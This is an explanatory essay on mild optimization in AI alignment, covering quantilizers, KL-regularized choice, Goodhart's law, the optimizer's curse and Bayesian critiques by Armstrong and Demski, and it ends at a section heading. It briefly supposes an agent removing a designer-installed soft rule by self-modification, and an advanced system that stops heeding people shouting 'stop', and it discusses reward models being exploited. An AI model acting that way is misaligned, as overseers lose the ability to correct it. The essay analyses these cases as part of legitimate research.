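# Is Mild Optimization a Principled Decision Rule or a Stopgap for Unmodeled Uncertainty?

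## What mild optimization is and what is disputed

Mild optimization, or soft optimization, is deliberate restraint in pursuing a goal. An agent that optimizes mildly scores its options but does not simply choose the one with the highest score. The idea belongs to decision theory and to research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It is motivated by the fact that scores are usually imperfect, and even a slight error may be what puts an option at the top. Critics reply that an agent aware of this danger should account for it in the scores and then choose the top option, and that restraint only patches a bad model. Defenders think restraint can be a sound decision rule in its own right.

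### Utility, proxies and Goodhart's law

Decision theorists describe what an agent cares about with a utility function, which gives better outcomes higher numbers. True utility, written V, ranks outcomes by how good they really are. Hardly anyone can write V down, so an agent uses a proxy it can compute, written U. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth gives the familiar examples of test scores for education, step counts for health, and GDP for welfare. Neth mostly studies proxies that depend on only some of the features that affect V, typically the measurable ones. A proxy can also give the right features the wrong weights, or track something that merely correlates with them.

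Options rarely lead to one certain outcome, so the agent also needs probabilities. Its prior is the probabilities it assigns to its hypotheses before the evidence comes in, and it revises them as evidence arrives. The expected utility of an option *a* is then the average utility of its possible outcomes *o*, each weighted by its probability:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid a] = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, V(o)$$

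Expected utility maximization means choosing the option for which this average is highest. An agent that is also uncertain about V itself can assign probabilities to several candidate utility functions and average over those too. A proxy maximizer instead treats U as correct and picks the option that scores highest on it.

The trouble with that policy goes by the name of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone leans on them for purposes of control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens:

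- Regressional: choosing by a noisy proxy also selects for the noise, so the winner tends to be worse than its score.
- Extremal: extreme scores turn up in unusual circumstances, where the ordinary relation between U and V no longer holds.
- Causal: the agent's own intervention breaks the link between U and V, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them.
- Adversarial: somebody with different goals exploits the proxy, as in the (possibly legendary) story of people breeding cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

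These do not count equally against maximizing. Suppose U and V follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, and the agent sees only U. The option with the highest U will probably disappoint, since part of its score is luck, yet it is still the best pick available. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles about alignment, credits this observation to Scott Garrabrant. So regressional error of this tidy kind gives no reason for restraint. The comfort disappears when some scores are far noisier than others. The same entry imagines five actions that are each worth \$10, with estimates that typically err by about \$2, and five that each lose \$20, with estimates that err by about \$100. The highest estimate will very likely belong to one of the bad five. (An agent that knew which estimates were noisy could discount them, which is the critics'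 point in miniature.)

### Soft rules and where they came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the idea in Arbital's *Mild optimization*. A powerful AI system asked to paint one car pink should paint it and stop, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score. The entry lists about a dozen other names for this, including "good-not-great optimization" and "optimehzation". In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor and colleagues (2016) included mild optimization among eight research problems. They wanted systems that do a good job and will probably succeed, without hunting for the cleverest plan available. They also observed that many existing systems are mild simply because they are weak. Mildness of this kind is not a decision rule, and it fades as systems improve.

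Giving an agent a modest goal is not enough to make it optimize mildly. Suppose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that a second pink car adds nothing. Yudkowsky points out that an expected utility maximizer still prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance, and there may always be some further extreme step that raises the chance again. Satisficing, which means accepting any option that meets a set threshold, comes closer, but it permits restraint without requiring it. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physics allows, which would easily meet the threshold.

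Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a more exact rule in 2015. It starts from a reference distribution: a probability distribution over options, thought to be fairly safe, from which the rule may depart only so far. It could, for instance, weight each action by how likely a person would be to take it. A quantilizer ranks the options by U and draws at random from the top fraction *q* of that distribution. Write *p*(*a*) for the reference probability of an option and *t* for the score at which the top fraction begins. The quantilizer then chooses *a* with probability

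$$\pi_q(a) = \begin{cases} p(a)/q & \text{if } U(a) > t \\ 0 & \text{if } U(a) < t \end{cases}$$

and options that score exactly *t* share whatever probability remains. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes the two ends of the scale. At *q* = 1 the rule just imitates the reference distribution. As *q* shrinks towards 0 it approaches plain maximization over the options that have some reference probability.

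The rule is attractive because it never makes an option more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the reference distribution, which limits expected hidden harm by the same factor. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of Taylor's work, puts the limit at ten times the reference distribution's expected harm for *q* = 0.1 and a hundred times for *q* = 0.01. Taylor derived the rule from a worst-case argument, discussed later. *New paper* also notes that much depends on choosing the reference distribution well, and that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

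The other soft rule that matters here grew out of engineering practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, developers first fit a reward model to people's judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model is a proxy, and a system that chases its score alone may end up exploiting its errors. For that reason, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the training objective typically includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, often the same model at an earlier stage of training. KL-regularized choice is this idea stated as a decision rule. The agent picks the distribution π over options that maximizes

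$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[U(a)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π departs from *p*, and β sets the price of departing. The solution has a simple form, which *GARDO* (2025) uses in work on image generators:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(a)\, e^{U(a)/\beta}$$

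Here *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rule shifts probability from low-scoring options to high-scoring ones. A large β keeps the agent close to the reference distribution, and a β near zero turns it into a proxy maximizer. (*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) attaches β to the score instead of the penalty, so there a large β means hard maximization.) Setting β is awkward in practice because, according to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a strong penalty ties the system to a reference policy that may be mediocre, and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy's mistakes.

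### A thousand plans

A small example illustrates the differences. An agent has 1,000 plans, all equally likely under the reference distribution. The proxy scores 900 of them at 4, 99 at 8, and one at 10. These scores match the plans' true values except for the plan that scores 10, which is a loophole with a true value of −100.

| Rule | Chance of the loophole | Average U | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
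| Proxy maximizer | 100% | 10 | −100 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | 10% | 8.20 | −2.80 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 1% | 8.02 | 6.92 |
| KL-regularized, β = 1 | 6.0% | 7.58 | 0.97 |
| KL-regularized, β = 3 | 0.6% | 5.21 | 4.57 |
| Draw from the reference distribution | 0.1% | 4.40 | 4.29 |

When *q* = 0.1, the top tenth contains the loophole and the 99 plans that score 8, so the average true value is (99 × 8 − 100) / 100 = 6.92. The proxy overrates the loophole by 110 points. This error averages 0.11 under the reference distribution and 1.10 under the quantilizer, and that tenfold increase is exactly the maximum under Taylor's result.

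The setting *q* = 0.1 is ideal in this example because the good plans and the loophole exactly fill the top tenth. An agent that does not know where the good plans end cannot count on choosing that value, and at *q* = 0.01 the average is already negative. The example also puts KL-regularized choice at a disadvantage, since its average never exceeds about 4.6 for any β. That rule favours higher scores even among the top plans, so at β = 1 the loophole is about seven times as likely as any single plan that scores 8, whereas a quantilizer treats every plan above its cut-off alike. A different spread of scores and errors could change the comparison.

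### Stopping short and choosing at random

Both of these rules combine two separable features. They stop short, meaning they don't put all the weight on the top score, and they choose at random.

An agent can stop short of the maximum score without randomizing. Someone who distrusts scores above 9 could pick a particular plan that scores 8 and get a true value of 8. Neth discusses such a strategy, "chill optimization," which is to increase the proxy as long as things seem to be getting better and stop when they start getting worse. An agent can also randomize without being mild, for example by tossing a coin between two options that tie for the highest score.

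In the thousand-plan example, the quantilizer's protection comes entirely from randomness. It chooses at random among the loophole and 99 better plans, so it has only a 1 in 100 chance of choosing the loophole. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) shows why some softer-looking rules lack this protection. Consider an agent that scores each action by U, subtracts a penalty if the action is improbable under the reference distribution, and takes the best. It tends to choose one fixed action, and if that action has a large hidden loss, the agent incurs all of it. With 1,000 equally likely plans, every plan gets the same penalty, so the ranking does not change and the agent chooses the loophole. KL-regularized choice avoids this problem because its penalty applies to the whole distribution. Putting all the probability on one plan would incur a penalty of β log 1,000, or about 6.9β,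 so the agent spreads its choices.

The distinction matters because different arguments support each part. If extreme scores are untrustworthy, that is a reason to stop short, but not obviously a reason to use lotteries. The case for lotteries depends much more on adversaries, who can prepare for a predictable choice. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski suggests that the adversarial form of Goodhart's law in particular seems to call for randomization. A critic may also object to only one part, granting that the agent should distrust the plan that scores 10 but asking why it should choose randomly among the rest.

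### Principled rule or stopgap

Suppose the agent in the example also believes that a plan that beats all the others is quite likely to be a loophole. If this belief is strong enough, the expected utility of that plan drops below 8. The agent then maximizes expected utility by taking one of the 99 good plans. It gets 8 every time, so it no longer gains anything by quantilizing, which yields 6.92 on average.

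A soft rule is a stopgap if the reason for using it disappears once the agent has explicitly modelled its uncertainty. It is principled if it follows from the agent's beliefs and values under defensible norms and continues to do so as the agent's model improves. A stopgap can still be worth having, since 6.92 is much better than −100 and good models are hard to get, but it cannot be an alternative to expected utility maximization as an account of how to choose.

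That definition depends heavily on what counts as "defensible norms". If maximizing expected utility were the only acceptable norm, soft rules would fail the test by stipulation. Some decision theorists defend other norms, such as guarding against the worst case when one has no trustworthy probabilities. A soft rule that followed from such a norm would pass if the norm itself were defensible. "Better modelling" is contentious too. *AISC team report: Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023) accepts that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about V always does best by maximizing. Its reason for turning to soft rules is doubt that real agents could have such beliefs. Whether this defends softness or concedes that it is a patch depends on whether an agent could, even in principle, form the missing beliefs.

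A third possibility is that softness is principled for the designer but not for the agent. The designer might suspect that U contains a loophole but be unable to find it, while the agent treats U as V. The agent would then see quantilizing with *q* = 0.1 as a loss, because it expects 8.02 instead of the 10 it could get by maximizing. Measured by V, however, quantilizing is better than maximizing by almost 107 points. The designer would therefore have a good reason to install the rule, and the agent would have a reason to remove it if it could alter itself.

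## The argument that a well-informed agent would simply maximize

The case against softness is short, and most of it is textbook decision theory:

1. An agent that is unsure what V is can put its uncertainty into a probability distribution over the functions that V might be.
2. A rational agent ranks its options by expected V, averaging over those functions as well as over outcomes.
3. It therefore takes the option with the highest expected V.
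4. A soft rule also gives some probability to other options. If their expected V is lower, the agent gives up value by its own lights. If it is equal, the soft rule is simply one way of maximizing.

If the earlier steps hold, the last two are hard to dispute, because an average of several values cannot exceed the largest of them. Anyone defending softness as a principle therefore has to reject or qualify the claim about probability distributions or the claim about ranking by expected V. The argument's advocates want the agent to maximize its best estimate of V, so they are not defending agents that maximize the proxy U.

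*AISC team report* explains why a good enough estimate would escape Goodhart's law. Noise tends to inflate the winner's raw score, even if U is right on average for each option taken singly. So let the agent replace each raw score with

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[V(a) \mid U]$$

which is the expected true utility of option *a* given all the scores the agent has seen. Picking the option with the highest *f* brings in no information that the agent had not already used, so the winner's expected true utility is exactly its *f*. The agent can still be unlucky, but its own beliefs give it no reason to expect disappointment.

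### The 1.8% threshold

In the thousand-plan example, suppose the agent trusts the scores of 4 and 8 but thinks there is a probability *p* that the plan scoring 10 is a loophole worth −100. If it isn't a loophole, it is worth its score. Its expected true utility is

$$(1-p) \cdot 10 + p \cdot (-100) = 10 - 110p$$

The suspect plan's expected true utility exceeds 8 only while *p* is below 2/110, about 1.8%. Above that threshold, the maximizer takes a plan worth 8. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 draws the suspect plan one time in a hundred regardless of *p*, so its expected true utility is 8.02 − 1.1*p*.

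| Probability of a loophole | Proxy maximizer | Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | Expected utility maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8.02 | 10 |
| 1% | 8.90 | 8.01 | 8.90 |
| 2/110 (about 1.8%) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10% | −1 | 7.91 | 8 |
| 100% | −100 | 6.92 | 8 |

By the agent's own estimate, the maximizer never does worse than the quantilizer. They do equally well only at the threshold, where the top hundred plans all have an expected value of 8, so it makes no difference which one the agent takes.

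The best choice of *q* depends on the same threshold. Stuart Armstrong complains in *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* (2020) that nobody has a principled way to set *q*, because a value that works well in one possible world may be disastrous in another. In the example, the best *q* is 0.001 (which amounts to taking the top plan) when *p* is below 2/110, and 0.1 when *p* is above it. So the agent has to know which side of the threshold *p* is on to choose *q* well, and if it knows that, it can maximize.

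The 1.8% threshold depends heavily on how bad the loophole would be. It falls to about 0.02% if the loophole is worth −10,000 and rises to 10% if it is worth −10. It also depends on how much the agent trusts the other plans. If each plan that scores 8 had a 1% chance of being worth −100, those plans would be worth only 6.92 on average, and the agent would stay with the top plan until *p* reached 2.8%. The agent therefore has to distrust the top plan more than the next ones down before it will switch, and a general distrust of high scores is not enough.

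Underestimating *p* also does much more harm than overestimating it. An agent that puts *p* at 5% when the plan is sound gives up 2 points. An agent that puts *p* at 1% when the plan is a loophole ends up 108 points worse off than if it had played safe. A critic of softness can reasonably answer that an agent unsure of *p* should estimate it on the high side, which is still setting probabilities and then maximizing. But the agent is then relying heavily on an estimate of V that may be wrong, and *AISC team report* observes that maximizing a mistaken estimate of expected V is still proxy maximization.

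### The optimizer's curse

The argument so far has not explained where *p* comes from. One reason to suspect an option's estimate is that it was the highest. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this problem the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper, which Luke Muehlhauser summarizes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). If three options are all truly worth 0, and the errors in their estimates average zero with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 0.85 on average, all of it error. With 30 options, that average rises to about 2.

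Smith and Winkler's remedy follows the argument above almost to the letter. The agent starts with a prior over the true values and a model of how accurate its estimates are. It applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, and takes the option with the highest revised average. If the true values follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance τ², and the estimate for option *i* adds independent normal noise with variance σᵢ², the revised value is

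$$\mathbb{E}[V_i \mid U_i] = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_i^2}\,(U_i - m)$$

The noisier the estimate, the more the agent pulls it back towards the mean.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post made up a test of this. Each of ten boxes holds some gold coins and has two numbers printed on it. The first is the number of coins plus an error, which is the difference between two dice rolls. The second is the number of sides on the dice. One box is labeled 50 with one-sided dice, so it holds exactly 50 coins. The other nine have 20-sided dice and are labeled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of these nine. A Bayesian could have guessed that their contents hardly differ, because the nine printed numbers have a variance of about 71.5 and the dice alone would produce 66.5. With those figures, the formula shrinks the estimate for the box labeled 60 to a little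 over 49 coins, so the agent takes the box with 50.

In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman cautions that the curse is that the estimates are over-optimistic, and the decisions based on them need not be bad. Shrinking equally noisy estimates leaves their order unchanged, as in the earlier case of normally distributed scores.

Unequal noise can make a maximizer pass over the highest-scoring options. In one example in *AISC team report*, each option's error has its own randomly drawn standard deviation, and the agent sees only the score. A very high score then mostly indicates a very large error. Expected true utility rises with the score up to a point and then falls back towards the average, so an agent that maximizes it chooses an option with a moderate score, without needing a separate rule for mild optimization.

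All this assumes that the prior and the noise estimates are sound. Arbital warns that if they contain a large flaw somewhere, a search over enough options will tend to find it.

### Knowing only that Goodhart's law exists

Smith and Winkler's agent knows a good deal about its own errors. Armstrong (2019), in *All I know is Goodhart*, asked how far an agent could get if it knew only that Goodhart's law exists. (Armstrong's letters run the other way, with U for true utility and V for the proxy.)

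Let W = V − U be the error in the proxy. The agent knows U and has a probability distribution over what W might be. Suppose this distribution is symmetric around zero, so that every possible error function W is exactly as probable as its mirror image −W. The mirror images cancel, and for any policy π, meaning a complete plan of action,

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi] = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] + \mathbb{E}[W \mid \pi] = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$$

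The agent maximizes the proxy exactly as if it had no doubts. A plan that scores 10 on the proxy but is equally likely to be worth −100 or 120 is still worth 10 on average. So uncertainty about V, however large, does not produce caution by itself.

But people who worry about Goodhart's law don't think the errors are symmetric. Armstrong imagines a nail factory in which V is the number of true nails and U is the number of straight pieces of metal. A powerful agent that maximizes U will produce vast numbers of metal pieces and very few nails. The mirror image of V is V′ = U − W = 2U − V, twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails. Maximizing U greatly increases V′, but it would be absurd to think that the factory's owner wants V′.

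Armstrong writes the worry as an inequality. Let π₀ be some default policy and π_U the policy that maximizes the proxy. To expect a harmful Goodhart effect is to believe that

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_0] > \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_U]$$

Substituting V = U + W and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[W \mid \pi_0] - \mathbb{E}[W \mid \pi_U] > C, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_U] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_0] \geq 0$$

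*C* is the proxy score the agent gains by maximizing, so it cannot be negative. If W satisfies the condition, −W does not. The agent therefore rules out at least half of its distribution, and the remaining errors no longer cancel. It now maximizes U + W′, where W′ is the average of the remaining errors. Each of them satisfies the condition, so W′ does too, and the agent now ranks even the default policy above the proxy's maximum. Armstrong also notes that *C* grows with the agent's power, because a stronger agent can push U higher, so the most powerful agents learn the most from knowing that the condition holds.

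In the thousand-plan example, the default could be a random draw from the reference distribution, which has an average score of 4.40, making *C* about 5.6. If the error on the top plan is equally likely to be −110 or +110, only −110 passes the test, and the agent then switches to a plan worth 8.

A commenter pointed out that this condition gives little protection, because it concerns only one policy, the proxy's exact maximum. If the example included another doubtful plan, with a score of 9.9 and its own independent error of plus or minus 110, the agent would have learned nothing about that plan and would take it, with an even chance of disaster. Armstrong did not dispute this, replying that "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information". A stronger assumption, such as that every policy with a very high proxy score is worse than the default, would also cover plans that score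 just below the maximum. But the commenter suspected that this might just be a complicated way of specifying a satisficer.

Armstrong returned to the mirror image in *The reverse Goodhart problem*, where V and V′ are formally symmetric because each can be defined from the other, given U. Goodhart effects are therefore harmful because of what people happen to value, not because of the mathematics of proxies. The Bayesian wants exactly this kind of information in the agent's prior.

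### How much caution maximizing supplies

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) argues that some outcomes that look like Goodhart failures may be correct. In its example, a robot can stand on a left, centre or right square, and each turn it can move one square or stay put. The robot thinks V is either V_L, which gives a point for every turn on the left square, or V_R, which gives a point for every turn on the right. Its credence is 50.1% in V_L and 49.9% in V_R.

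The maximizer goes left and stays there forever, earning an expected 0.501 points a turn. Alternating would earn less, because the robot earns nothing while it crosses the centre. Staying left still looks like a caricature of Goodhart's law, since a difference of 0.2 percentage points makes V_R count for nothing. But Armstrong also evaluates the plan by V_R before anyone knows which function will be more probable. At that stage, the plan is better by V_R than alternating, because an even chance of the full score is worth more than a share of the turns minus travelling time, and V_R gives grounds for objecting only after the credences are known.

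If the result still seems wrong, Armstrong thinks this is because people know something about V that the example leaves out. For instance, most goods have diminishing returns. Suppose that after *n* turns on a square the next turn there is worth 1/(log *n* + 1) points instead of 1, and that the robot discounts later turns. The best policy then visits both squares infinitely often, however lopsided the robot's credences, as long as neither is zero.

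That guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Ignoring travel and discounting, the robot should first go right when the expected value of another turn on the left falls below that of a first turn on the right. With credences of 90% in V_L and 10% in V_R, this happens after about 3,000 turns. With 99% and 1%, it takes about 10⁴² turns.

The robot's choice also depends on which compromises are available. Armstrong adds two squares, one worth 0.7 points under V_L and 0.5 under V_R, the other the reverse. The first has an expected value of about 0.60 points a turn, compared with 0.501 for the left square, so the robot settles on the first. It would return to the left square only if its credence in V_L rose above 62.5%. But the same calculation would also send the robot to a square that gives 1.5 points under V_L and −0.1 under V_R, where it does harm by the standard of V_R.

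Armstrong's earlier *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) uses more variables. People value five known variables and 100 of another 1,000 candidates, but the agent does not know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000 units, and spending *x* on a variable raises it to √*x*. A proxy maximizer that counts only the known variables spends 200 on each and nothing on the rest. Some of the candidates are "stiff" and cost 40 times as much to raise. If V is the average of the 105 variables that matter, an expected utility maximizer spreads its budget more widely but still neglects the stiff ones. If V is the lowest of the 105, neglecting any one of them is enough to keep V low. With 40 stiff variables, there is only about a 1.4% chance that none of them matters, so the agent has to treat practically every variable as vital.

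The agent maximizes in both versions, and its uncertainty is the same. The extra care comes from the form of V. That is welcome if value really is fragile in this way, but somebody has to know it and put it in. *When Goodharting is optimal* ends with four conditions under which people shouldn't "unduly fear" Goodhart effects:

1. The agent maximizes the probability-weighted mixture of the candidate functions instead of just the most likely candidate.
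2. The ideal function is among the candidates, and the agent's prior does not penalize it.
3. The candidates are on comparable scales.
4. Any diminishing returns in the ideal function are explicit in the learning process.

Armstrong expects the second to be the hardest to ensure. Learning methods usually favour simple hypotheses, and human values are probably complicated, so the right function may start at a disadvantage or be absent.

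Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, pointed out that the robot in this story cannot learn more about V. If it could, acting on the most likely function, or on the current mixture, would almost always be worse than finding out which function is correct. Over *N* turns, going left at once earns about 0.501*N* points. A robot that spent *k* turns finding out and then went to the correct square would earn about *N* − *k*, so it should be willing to spend nearly half its turns learning. Armstrong agreed that an agent in a learning process should not act as if it weren't in one. If anything, Shah's point helps the critics of softness, because an expected utility maximizer already counts the value of information and will hold back while it has something worth learning.

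### Turning a reason for caution into a better mixture

Having shown that maximizers can be cautious, Armstrong argued in 2021 that they don't need a rival form of caution, the maxmin rule, which chooses the option whose worst value across a set of candidate utility functions is highest. Anyone who prefers this rule to a Bayesian mixture, the probability-weighted average of the candidates, presumably has a reason, perhaps that the mixture runs some risk that the maxmin rule avoids. But then one can ask how bad the risk is and how much one would give up to avoid it, and build the answers into the mixture. The improved mixture would guard against the risk and could still trade that protection against other gains.

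Armstrong tested this on three lists of variables. Goods add value in proportion to their amount. Necessities, such as the existence of conscious minds, make all the goods worthless if they fail. Hazards, such as suffering, do exponentially growing harm as they get worse. The agent knows how many variables on each list really matter but not which ones. Every possible selection σ gives a candidate for V:

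$$V_\sigma = \Big(\sum_{i \in \sigma} g_i\Big) \prod_{j \in \sigma} H(c_j) - \sum_{k \in \sigma} e^{-h_k}$$

Here the *g*s are goods, the *c*s are necessities, and the *h*s are hazards, for which lower numbers are worse. *H* is 1 when a necessity is positive and 0 otherwise.

The mixture weights every good by its chance of mattering. If a necessity fails, the mixture reduces the value of the goods by the chance that this necessity was real. A serious hazard brings an exponential penalty, also scaled by its chance of mattering, so the mixture is far from reckless. The hard minimum differs most from the mixture in how it treats necessities. Armstrong imagines a list of a trillion trillion of them, only one of which is real. The minimum treats the loss of any item on the list as fatal. If one item is already lost, the worst case for the goods is already zero, so the agent would sacrifice almost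 all the goods, however much they are worth, for a minuscule chance of getting that item back.

Armstrong admitted that the comparison was somewhat uneven, because the mixture took careful work to construct, while the minimum was just the lowest value among the same functions. A maxmin rule designed with equal care over trade-offs would start to look much like the mixture. Armstrong called the general claim "not fully proven".

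The argument works well when the agent has, or can supply, probabilities and losses for whatever calls for caution. The earlier calculation represented distrust of the top plan as *p*, and that was enough to outdo the quantilizer. It is less clear how to use a guarantee, such as the quantilizer's limit on expected hidden harm. The limit is a reason to use the quantilizer, but it doesn't include an estimate of how likely any particular plan is to be harmful, which a mixture needs. Armstrong's answer was that anyone who knew such theorems could use them to design a better mixture. This may be right, but Armstrong did not construct one.

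Armstrong also granted that the cruder maxmin rule might be safer in practice than a mixture, because people may be bad at writing down everything they care about and the mixture would then be full of their mistakes. Ideally an AI system would correct for these mistakes, but its designers may be unable to tell it about biases that distort how they see their own biases.

### Scales and missing variables

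When V is uncertain, an agent needs more than probabilities to rank options by expected V. Neth notes that multiplying a utility function by any positive number normally leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. This is harmless with a single function, but it can change the ranking when an agent averages several. If V_R awarded 1.01 points a turn instead of 1, it would represent the same preferences, yet the robot would go right instead of left, because 0.499 × 1.01 is about 0.504. Armstrong's condition about comparable scales is meant to address this. Rescaling stops functions that use large numbers from dominating, but Armstrong concedes that every standard method introduces some distortion of its own. So the agent's beliefs do not determine what it should maximize unless someone also chooses a scale.

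Missing variables are a much bigger problem for the argument, as Armstrong acknowledges. If the candidates for V mention only world GDP and human survival, no weighting of them will make an agent care about happiness. The 2021 analysis found that misjudging how many of the listed variables matter does fairly little damage, since it only rescales parts of the mixture. Leaving out an important variable, or putting it on the wrong list, can be ruinous.

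A theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which Neth reproduces, shows why. Suppose every feature of the world takes resources to provide, and a proxy rises with some features but doesn't depend on the rest. An agent that maximizes the proxy will drive the other features to their lowest possible level, because any resources used on them could go to features that raise the proxy. The theorem also applies to Bayesian mixtures, because if none of the candidate functions depends on a feature, their average doesn't either.

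In Neth's example, V is happiness *x* plus beauty *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to combinations with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The world starts with 3 of each, so V is 6. An agent that doesn't know about beauty raises happiness to about 4.25 and cuts beauty to 0, so V falls to 4.25. If the agent instead has credence *w* that beauty matters, it maximizes *x* + *wy*. At *w* = 0.5, V reaches about 6.47, close to the maximum of 6.64. At *w* = 0.25, V stays at 6, and at *w* = 0.1 it falls to 5.05, which is worse than leaving the world alone. Below about *w* = 0.05, the agent still cuts beauty to 0. As Armstrong's second condition requires, the agent has to give the right function fairly high credence, not just include it among the possibilities.

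The method had other gaps. When a reader of the 2018 post asked how it coped with adversaries, Armstrong answered, "It doesn't, not really." The post also leaves open where the list of candidate variables would come from and what an agent should do about a variable that people might want either high or low. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), Armstrong acknowledged that people may have uncertainty about V that nobody can currently imagine, and so nobody could put into an agent's model. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* quotes this passage. Demski replied that the true function will generally be missing from the hypotheses of an agent much smaller than the world it lives in. Armstrong accepted that the approach needs realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses.

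Armstrong defines V as whatever a specified process would construct from people's preferences, so the correct answer belongs to the set of hypotheses by definition, provided the set is large enough. But the specification may itself be wrong. Arbital discusses this danger by adding a formal target T, which is what the designers have told the agent to estimate. U is then the agent's current estimate of T. Learning brings U closer to T but does not close any gap between T and V. Suppose the designers define T by reference to human brains, in a way that makes feeding people heroin the optimum. A young AI system knows little about brains, so it is unsure about T and takes a shouted warning as evidence. A more advanced system scans a brain and resolves the uncertainty that had made it careful, so it no longer has a reason to treat people shouting "stop!" as information about T.

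## When the truth is missing from the agent's hypotheses

The case for maximizing began with the claim that an agent can put its uncertainty about V into a probability distribution. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski grants that if V were a random draw from that distribution, or if the distribution captured exactly what the agent believes, the agent could do no better than maximize the average, and the calculation would already account for every form of Goodhart's law. But an agent that is a small part of the world it models will probably meet neither condition. At best, its prior will be good enough, and it is surprisingly hard to say what "good enough" requires.

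### Outvoting the true utility function

A weighted average of utility functions is itself a utility function. If all the candidates are somewhat wrong, their average usually is too, and Demski sees no reason why it should withstand heavy optimization when the candidates would not. The average may be closer to V and withstand more optimization than the candidates do, but it differs from them only in degree.

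The obvious remedy, a broad prior that gives some weight to every candidate that seems at all reasonable, may not protect V even if V is one of the candidates. Suppose four candidates rate plans from 0 to 10, and V has a weight of 0.4 while its three rivals have 0.2 each.

| Plan | Rating by V | Rating by each rival | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 5.8 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6.0 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

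If only A and B are available, the maximizer takes B, the worst possible plan under V, even though V is twice as probable as any of its rivals. Demski's rough analysis is that V needs a weight above one half to be sure of any consideration. In this example, if V had more than half the weight, A would average more than 5 and B less than 5, so the maximizer would take A. A weight just above one half guarantees little. If some plan scores 10 under V, and V has weight *w*, the maximizer's choice scores at least 20 − 10/*w* under V, which is 3.3 when *w* = 0.6 and 8.9 when *w* = 0.9.

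Plan C would rescue V, but such a compromise is not guaranteed to exist. The comments on Demski's essay describe an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should make paperclips or staples. The agent might look for an object that serves as both, but if that object is bulkier, the agent may do better on average by filling the universe with whichever of the two takes fewer resources to make.

Candidates that gained weight by fitting the same evidence about people should agree on a good deal, which makes compromises like C more likely. Demski accepts this for ordinary plans, on which people have given feedback. Strange plans are far more numerous, and the candidates disagree about them more, so the plan with the highest average may well be a strange one. Some candidates will rate the winning plan badly, but, as Demski put it, "They just happen to be out-voted." A commenter answered that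 the agent ought to ask people for clarification whenever a plausible candidate rates a plan very badly. Demski thought this would help up to a point. Some information will take more effort to get than it is worth, and eventually the agent may be left with candidates that no available evidence can separate, in which case it will optimize the remaining mixture.

Armstrong had three replies. The first was the constructive definition of V already described. The second was that an agent doesn't have to foresee every future problem, as long as its preferences would lead it to recognize a problem when it came up. The third was that total sacrifice is a danger only if V is roughly linear in resources. If V falls steeply when something essential is lost, the agent will hesitate to lose it. In the example, B's average would drop from 6 to 2 if its rating under V were −10 instead of 0, and any rating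 below −0.5 would make the agent prefer A. This drops the assumption that all four functions share a scale from 0 to 10, so somebody must already know that V's losses are steep compared with those of its rivals. Armstrong said that this is the kind of information one has to put in.

Demski still expected a more robust method to come from theories that don't assume realizability, partly because people don't exactly have a utility function. Demski also pointed out that there are ways to combine candidates other than averaging. An agent could raise each rating to the power of its weight and multiply the results. Plan A would then get about 4.9 and plan B would get 0. For plans whose outcomes are certain, this gives the same ranking as averaging the logarithms of the ratings, which amounts to giving every candidate steep losses near zero. But if any candidate rates a plan 0, the plan's score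 is 0, however implausible that candidate is. Demski expected the proposal to have problems of its own.

### Updating without calibration

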